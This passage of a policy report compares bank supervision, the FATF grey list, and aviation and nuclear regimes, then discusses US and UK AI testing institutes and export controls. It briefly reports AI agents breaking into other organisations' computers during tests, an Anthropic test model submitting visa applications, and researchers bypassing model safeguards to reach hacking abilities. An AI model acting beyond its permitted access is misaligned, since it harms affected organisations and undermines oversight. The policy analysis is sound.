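Defenders of local supervision argue that local officials know more about the banks. The de Larosière Group left daily supervision with national authorities partly because they were "closest to the markets". An official who lives in a region may know which property developers are in difficulty before it appears in any accounts.

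However, the banks that state examiners treated more generously were more likely to fail, which is not what we would expect if the examiners were generous because they knew more. The American evidence is also a hard test of the case against local examiners, because the banks in the rotation averaged only about $95 million to $160 million in assets at the start of the study, and local knowledge should matter most for banks of that size.

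European evidence gives the objection more support. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares how banks treated loans to the same firm after the ECB took over supervision of some of them. Banks that moved to the ECB had to hold more capital against such a loan than banks that stayed with their national supervisor. National supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the ECB ended this. But banks' risk models also became less informative under the ECB, which suggests that the central supervisor knew less about them. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that remained under national supervision.

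Both findings can be true, because a supervisor can know about a bank's problems and still be unwilling to act on them. The joint teams are meant to solve this by using national staff for their knowledge and leaving the decision to people whose own towns would not be affected by a branch closure. This works only if the national members report candidly, but their careers and salaries still depend mostly on their home authorities. The shift of risky loans to smaller banks is harder for the teams to fix. Any threshold for central supervision leaves some firms below it, so the central supervisor has to watch what business moves to them.

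## International standards enforced by others: money laundering, aviation and nuclear safety

The European Central Bank can fine banks and withdraw their licences because European governments gave it those powers by law. Most international bodies have no such powers, and some rely on outsiders to enforce their standards. The main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989 to set rules against money laundering, the practice of making criminal income look legitimate. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. The American think tank CNAS (2022) described it as a Paris-based body of 65 people. Even so, almost every country has changed its laws to meet FATF's rules.

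### How the grey list works

FATF's 40 Recommendations set out the laws and agencies a country needs. For example, a country must criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The Recommendations are not legally binding. FATF (2025) lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same rules.

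Experts from other countries and international organisations evaluate each country in turn. They compare its laws with the Recommendations, visit to see how well the system works, and rate both. A country with too many failing ratings gets time to improve, and if it does not improve enough, FATF puts it on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates, and the blacklist is for more serious cases. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June 2026. Four of them left in October, and the blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

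Côte d'Ivoire was one of the four. FATF listed it in October 2024, and it agreed to an action plan on financial supervision, investigations and information sharing, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). In June 2026 FATF judged that the country had substantially completed the plan, and assessors then visited to check that the reforms were in use. FATF removed it from the list on 30 October. At the same meeting, FATF warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless the country made tangible improvements by the next one, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

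American banks use the grey list because their own regulators fine them for dealing with criminals. Grey-listing itself forbids no transactions, and the banks don't even have to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a listed country. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on the lists, put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks must examine riskier customers more closely, but it is often unclear who counts as risky, and the grey list is a simple criterion they can put into a risk model. Customers in listed countries then wait longer for payments and pay more for them, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. Although banks seldom ask for stricter regulation, local banks may respond by asking their own government for it.

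FATF therefore depends on the power to impose penalties, but national regulators hold that power. If American and European regulators stopped fining banks, the banks would have much less reason to consult FATF's list.

### What listing costs a country

The size of the loss is disputed. The highest broad estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81. Capital flows depend on so many things, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, that researchers can get different answers by choosing different controls. Kida and Paetzold therefore used an algorithm to select, from 2,842 candidates, the variables that helped to predict either capital inflows or the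 listing itself. They then included all of these in an ordinary regression.

They estimate that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5. This would be a severe shock, since only about one in four of the developing countries in their data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. However, the main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and using only one reduces it to 4.8 per cent. Listings also made up 0.7 per cent of the observations, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. Their charts show inflows recovering after the initial fall.

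Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. To isolate the effect of the formal announcement, it excludes money that investors had already withdrawn during the evaluation, so its estimate should be lower. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

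Other work has found no reliable effect. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concluded that banks moved money away from listed countries, and Kida and Paetzold cite her estimate as a 15 to 16 per cent fall in bank inflows. But that estimate covered only ten listed countries, because data were missing for the others. When other researchers used all 47, the effect shrank to about 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant fall in portfolio investment. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field depend on which countries are in the sample and how researchers define a listing.

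Listing probably costs some countries money, but 7.6 per cent of GDP looks too high for a typical one. The real cost may matter less than the cost governments expect. If a finance minister believes that a listing will drive away investors, the threat can work even when the belief is exaggerated. It would work less well if governments noticed that other countries had lost little.

### Whether listed countries change their laws

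The evidence on laws is stronger. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. The attacks of 11 September that year gave governments an obvious reason to do so, but by 2009 only about 20 had strong laws. FATF began its current listing system in February 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had such laws.

Morse also found that almost all listed countries adopted a strong law within 60 months, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of doing so. She estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Yet none of the countries that ended up on the list had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of the countries FATF never listed. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

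The comparison does not isolate the effect of banks and investors. A listed country also gets a specific plan and repeated checks, and it cannot leave the list until it has carried out the plan. Diplomatic embarrassment may matter too. The best evidence for market pressure is that countries changed their laws fastest where cross-border banking was most important. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little after the first grey-listing but fell sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing, and the remittance industry pressed for reform. In Türkiye, FATF also had to threaten to suspend the country's membership.

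### Laws on paper, poor countries and powerful members

A country can satisfy much of the standard by passing a law and then do little to enforce it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. But field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers properly, and wealthy countries were among the worst. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that in the least developed countries, assessors rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined.

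This resembles the American cybersecurity orders, where agencies complied best with the requirements DHS could check by scanning. Reading a statute takes much less work than finding out whether police and bank supervisors use it. FATF's new round of evaluations gives more weight to effectiveness and, according to ACAMS's *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations*, will take six years instead of ten. FATF (2025) gives the countries concerned three years to carry out priority reforms. Assessors still disagree about what an effective system looks like, and nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

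Banks can also punish a country more than FATF intends. A small, poor country may bring a large bank so little profit that closing accounts is cheaper than checking them. Morse says that Caribbean countries which used to have four or five international banks now have one each, and that for a while no bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Other banking rules caused some of these withdrawals. The financial harm can also continue after a country reforms. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after leaving the list. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should forgive a firm once it reforms, but FATF cannot make banks resume business with a country it has taken off the list.

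Al-Jarani argues that developing countries cannot spare the money to meet the standards but also cannot withstand being blacklisted. FATF has partly accepted this criticism. Under the criteria in FATF (2024), it prioritizes reviewing its own members, most high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It leaves out the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity.

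Powerful members have mostly avoided being listed. FATF has listed 87 countries, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. After Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands joined the grey list, only three of the places on it were in the Global North, all of them small economies. FATF has grey-listed members such as Greece and Türkiye, but it has never listed the United States, where people can still hide money through trusts and real estate. Russia, whose membership is suspended, is on neither the grey list nor the black list. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, with publication due in December.

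Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judge one another, much as national supervisors do on the European Banking Authority's board. Lin, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wants independent oversight because individual states have tried to influence FATF's decisions. Tom Keatinge, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wants higher standards for the international financial centres that handle illicit money. Both changes would make the verdicts fairer, but an adverse verdict would still harm Haiti more than the United States, because foreign banks can do without Haitian customers but not without access to dollars.

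### Aviation audits and market bans

Governments enforce international aviation standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency founded under a 1944 treaty, writes safety standards for civil aviation. It audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, including any "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the United States and the European Union can restrict airlines' access to their markets.

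The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator does not, airlines from that country may generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline that a state oversees, so its bans can be more precise than the grey list, which affects all of a country's banks, however careful they are.

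In 2015 ICAO found that Thailand's regulator had not properly certified the country's airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand created a new regulator and began to recertify its airlines, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025, more than seven years later. Outside enforcers can therefore keep up pressure long after the standard-setter has withdrawn its warning.

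### Nuclear safety and nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate regimes for safety and weapons. States must follow its safety standards, such as those for reactor design, only in projects that receive the agency's help. Under a 1994 convention, states also report on the safety of their reactors and question one another at review meetings, but they face no penalty for a poor report. Reactor operators sell most of their electricity at home, so foreign customers have little influence, although insurers and other operators can apply some pressure.

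The IAEA's safeguards are treaty-based inspections to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections, and the IAEA's board can report serious breaches to the UN Security Council. The Council can then order every UN member to restrict trade with the offender. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

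Security Council sanctions are far stronger than a grey-listing, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement by 1993, and the agency's board reported the country to the Council that year and again in 2003. The Council's members did not agree to impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

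### When outsiders will enforce a standard

Third-party enforcement works only if someone publishes a verdict that outsiders trust and can easily use. The outsiders must have their own reason to act on it, and the target must need their business. Morse's 2019 paper gives similar conditions for the grey list: the assessor must be credible, and the countries it monitors must compete for capital.

Aviation meets these conditions well. The audits are public, American and European regulators want to protect their own passengers, and foreign airlines want to fly to New York and Paris. Reactor safety mostly fails the last two, because the neighbours who would suffer from an accident are seldom important customers of the reactor. The grey list works on countries that depend on foreign banks. It would have little effect on North Korea, which has been on the blacklist for years and has few banking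 links left to lose.

A system for judging countries' compliance also takes time to build. FATF spent about a decade on rules and peer evaluations before it first tried to enforce its Recommendations in 2000, and it revised its listing process repeatedly before adopting the current one in 2010. AI has no comparable set of agreed rules that assessors could apply to a country.

### Certifying countries for AI

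*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system, modeled partly on ICAO and FATF. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI and certify the states that meet them, leaving each government responsible for its own developers. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs. Enforcing both bans could be a condition of certification. A state that ignored the bans would then risk losing its own certificate, which is a stronger incentive than FATF can offer.

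A later proposal, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), relies more on chips. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control over chips to keep non-members from undercutting the rules. The American government tried something related in January 2025, when it published a rule that limited exports of advanced chips to most countries but gave better access to data centre operators that met security requirements. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The security requirements mainly addressed theft and diversion rather than the safety of AI models, but the episode shows how quickly enforcement policy can change when it depends on one government.

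Chip controls look more practical than import bans. A handful of companies make most advanced chips, which have to be physically shipped. Import bans would be harder to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and many AI services reach customers over the internet. A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it, and that country might have to defend it under world trade rules.

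The larger problem is that the pressure would be weakest on the United States and China, where it is most needed because their companies build most of the leading models. Few countries could do without American chips and AI services, and China has been developing its own chips to depend less on imports. If the new organisation found American regulation inadequate, its members would be in much the same position as banks would be if FATF listed the United States.

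Certification would probably work better against a smaller country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. Those developers would need imported chips and foreign customers, so the threat of losing both would be serious. Deterring such countries would still be useful, because governments often hesitate to regulate an industry that might move abroad. But the main AI powers would first have to agree on a standard and enforce it at home.

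Assessors could also easily certify a country that had copied a good AI law but left its regulator without money or staff, much as some countries did with money laundering laws. They would need to examine the regulator's budget, experts and decisions in actual cases. Even a good assessment would come too slowly to stop a particular release. Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, spent two years on the grey list. The threat of losing certification could at most push a state to give its own regulator the power to block releases.

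A closer copy of FATF would give cloud companies the role that banks have now. Cloud companies rent out the computers that many developers use to train models, and in January 2024 the American government proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers. If they also had to examine customers from countries with weak AI oversight more closely, and regulators fined those that did not, they would want a credible list of such countries, just as banks do. They might also stop serving small countries, because checking a few customers there would cost more than the business was worth.

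## The American and British AI institutes and the White House accord

A central body needs people who can test models themselves to judge whether a country regulates AI well or whether a developer's model is safe. The United States and the United Kingdom set up institutes to do this testing in 2023. Neither institute can order a developer to do anything, and each can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The British institute has several times the money and staff of the American one, so comparing them gives some idea of what more resources achieve without authority over developers.

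### The American centre's tasks and money

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned it more towards national security and foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the events that tested its standing happened while it was still CAISI.

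NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and works on test methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would put it in an awkward position if it ever had to help enforce an international standard.

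No statute sets out these tasks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, although it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, according to the think tank IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million of this. The other $5 million was half of a loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund that covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so a third of the budget was temporary. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, gives the budget as $10 million a year, apparently without the loan.

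At IFP's assumed full cost of about $350,000 per employee, $15 million would pay for only about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contractors. That cost assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. IFP also thinks senior researchers would need higher pay than that scale allows, which NIST can offer under special hiring rules.

IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do everything the administration has assigned it would cost $84 million. IFP wants CAISI to grow, but the administration evidently agrees that $15 million is too little. It asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, along with 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Several bills would give CAISI more money or a basis in statute.

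### Three directors and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official quoted in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November. Other staff have also left.

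In May the Commerce Department removed part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and discourage companies from using insecure Chinese models.

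The halt was not total, since NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The administration may have objected mainly to reports on American models, but AP still reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two months before the halt, the administration's budget request had included $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

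Publication matters more to CAISI than it would to a regulator, because customers, insurers and legislators can act on a published verdict, as banks do with the money laundering grey list. Without publication, CAISI depends on the developer or a senior official to act on its findings.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, a news website. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told AP that it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, while others feared that the White House might soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Both could happen. The intelligence directors found that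 closeness to the president mattered a great deal, but a testing centre also needs outsiders to believe its results.

Meanwhile, CAISI has continued its technical work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI to measure how much models help with work that could be harmless or dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models and found that even those that recognised a question as risky usually answered it. This is useful work for a standard-setter, but no developer has to change its model because of the result.

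### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two models it had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

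The letter relied on export control powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, can privately inform a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities, and an American company had told senior officials about it.

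Mayer Brown doubts that the law reaches this far. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its source code, as controlled technology. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the letter, which made it harder for others to judge the legal case. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) warned that the new use of the power raised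 questions for the whole industry.

Accounts of CAISI's part in the decision differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model a few days before the decision, but that its findings had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Both accounts could be true if CAISI gave a technical opinion and others decided what to do about it. Kessler also said the departments that normally review export licences had not formally reviewed the letter, because the procedure did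 not require it.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

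Also on 26 June, another developer, apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, announced that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a marginal role in this decision too.

The episode shows that the American government can stop the use of a model within a day or so, even without an AI law. The threat probably influences other developers. But Anthropic had no standard beforehand specifying which safeguards would be good enough, so the only lesson a competitor could draw was to stay on good terms with officials. Under the deterrence condition, a large penalty discourages a particular breach only if firms know what counts as one. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent process grounded in technical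 facts.

Export control is also a poor fit for the danger because it aims to keep technology from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, an American criminal could have kept using the models. Funding was also poorly matched to expertise. CAISI had most of the expertise on what the models could do but only $15 million, while BIS had $122 million for enforcement and was asking for $301 million.

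### The UK AI Security Institute

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP, which leaves out the loan, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. Both ratios imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, which fits the institute's own figure of £66 million a year. The gap is even larger as a share of public spending, and IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share.

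AISI has advertised technical posts at salaries of up to about £145,000. This is high for the British civil service, but close in dollars to the federal salary that IFP assumes for CAISI. AISI's larger staff therefore seems to come mostly from its larger budget rather than better pay. Both institutes pay far less than the companies whose models they test, so they have to recruit people who care about the work or want the experience.

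Developers act on what the institutes find. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That may overstate the difference, because CAISI was under orders not to publish at about that time, and developers may have left out its findings for the same reason. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A small team can evidently find serious problems, but more staff allow an institute to test more models in more depth, which matters when several developers release new ones every few months.

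AISI's access to models has been less reliable. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given AISI pre-release access. In 2025 Google let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, according to Time, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. AISI could not penalize Google, which suffered only some bad publicity.

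Developers have their own good reasons to cooperate when the institute looks for ways around their safeguards. They would rather AISI found a flaw before a criminal did, and many flaws are cheap to fix. Downs and colleagues would call such cooperation shallow, because developers have reason to fix these flaws anyway.

AISI may have more influence through the rest of the British government than over developers directly. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and informs regulators that do have legal powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. CAISI's experts had no comparable position when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable. Some of AISI's advantage is therefore political. A larger budget would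 not automatically bring it, and it could disappear under a prime minister less interested in the subject.

### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order on how the government would gain access to new models. He had postponed a nearly identical version in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

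Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and its director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the trusted partners that would use it early.

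The government's access lasts for up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order does not say what happens if the testers need more time or conclude that the model is dangerous, so presumably the developer may go ahead in either case.

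The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The May draft left Commerce out of the consultation. CAISI still has a role in the testing framework, according to CNA's report on the plan to move CAISI officials.

The order also bars using its section on frontier models to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing them. Yet less than two weeks later, Commerce demanded a licence from Anthropic. The demand did not formally contradict the order, because the exclusion covers only that section and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, but it shows that the framework is less voluntary than it looks. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that BIS could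 restrict the models of companies that ignored the order's procedure, according to S&P Global. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to back persuasion with penalties, except that the only penalty is drastic and its legal basis is uncertain.

The administration met the leading developers at the White House in early August and finalised the framework that month, but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes smaller developers' complaints about the secrecy. There is a fair case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, since companies that did not attend the meeting cannot prepare for it and outsiders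 cannot check whether those that did are following it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to relying on trust in institutions instead of evidence that others can verify.

### The accord of 29 September

By September public concern had shifted to AI agents, systems that act on their own, because some had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

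Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four steps that each company agreed to take:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
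- **An external auditor.** An independent firm makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee should make sure the company fixes the problems the reports identify. Nobody outside the company has this job, since the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The accord leaves open turning these steps into law "over time".

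On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

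These dates improve on the accord, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. CISA's email order suggests that such deadlines work well when outsiders can see who is late. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so the companies will choose them before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. The companies are also writing the standards and paying the auditors. None of the four steps, as the two law firms describe them, obliges a company to publish an audit or show it to the government.

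Writing standards together also carries a legal risk. Competitors that meet regularly to agree on how they will conduct their business may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Grid companies write NERC's standards under a statute, and a federal commission checks the effect on competition. The accord gives its signatories no comparable protection.

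### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said after the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

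No statute gives the Force authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the White House has disclosed no budget for it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for reporting on AI's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force agreed at its first meeting to commission the president's science advisers to study the risks, but discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord.

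That week the Force's leaders also dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. OpenAI and others had disclosed some incidents weeks or months late, and a few only after outside researchers discovered them. Michael is building a system for developers to report breaches and other failures. According to CNA, the Force met in November to discuss his progress on national reporting standards, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

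Protection from legal consequences could well increase reporting by victims, who often stay silent because they fear lawsuits. It does less to encourage reporting by a developer that wants to hide its own model's misconduct. The Force has not said what it would do to such a developer, and it has no penalties of its own to impose.

The Force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and sue them, and Kupor's office could make it easier for agencies to hire AI experts. The Force could be effective if its leaders used these powers for a common purpose. But Ferguson has to act within the consumer protection and competition laws, whatever the Force decides, and Clayton has no authority over private companies.

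### Self-policing and existing law

The administration argues that existing law is adequate and that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China that can have only one winner. Ferguson warns that large companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals, and both he and Trump promise to strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". To support self-policing, the administration could cite OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. The companies also know their own models much better than any agency does, especially one with a budget as small as CAISI's.

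Critics reply that the companies do not bear most of the harm when something goes wrong. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the companies' intentions match the public interest closely enough to justify so much faith, and noted that failures will matter more as models improve. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is limited evidence for self-policing, because Congress, regulators and the press were watching the company at the time, and a competitor could have decided differently without breaking any rule.

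The FTC is the best test of the argument from existing law. It has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, neither of which CAISI can do. The investigation could also give the accord some legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC can treat the statement as deception, as it has done for years with companies that broke their own privacy policies.

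Enforcement through the FTC is slow, however. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception; it must first obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. It also acts mostly after a model is already in use. And it can hold companies only to what they have promised, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the minimum standards due in January as vague as possible.

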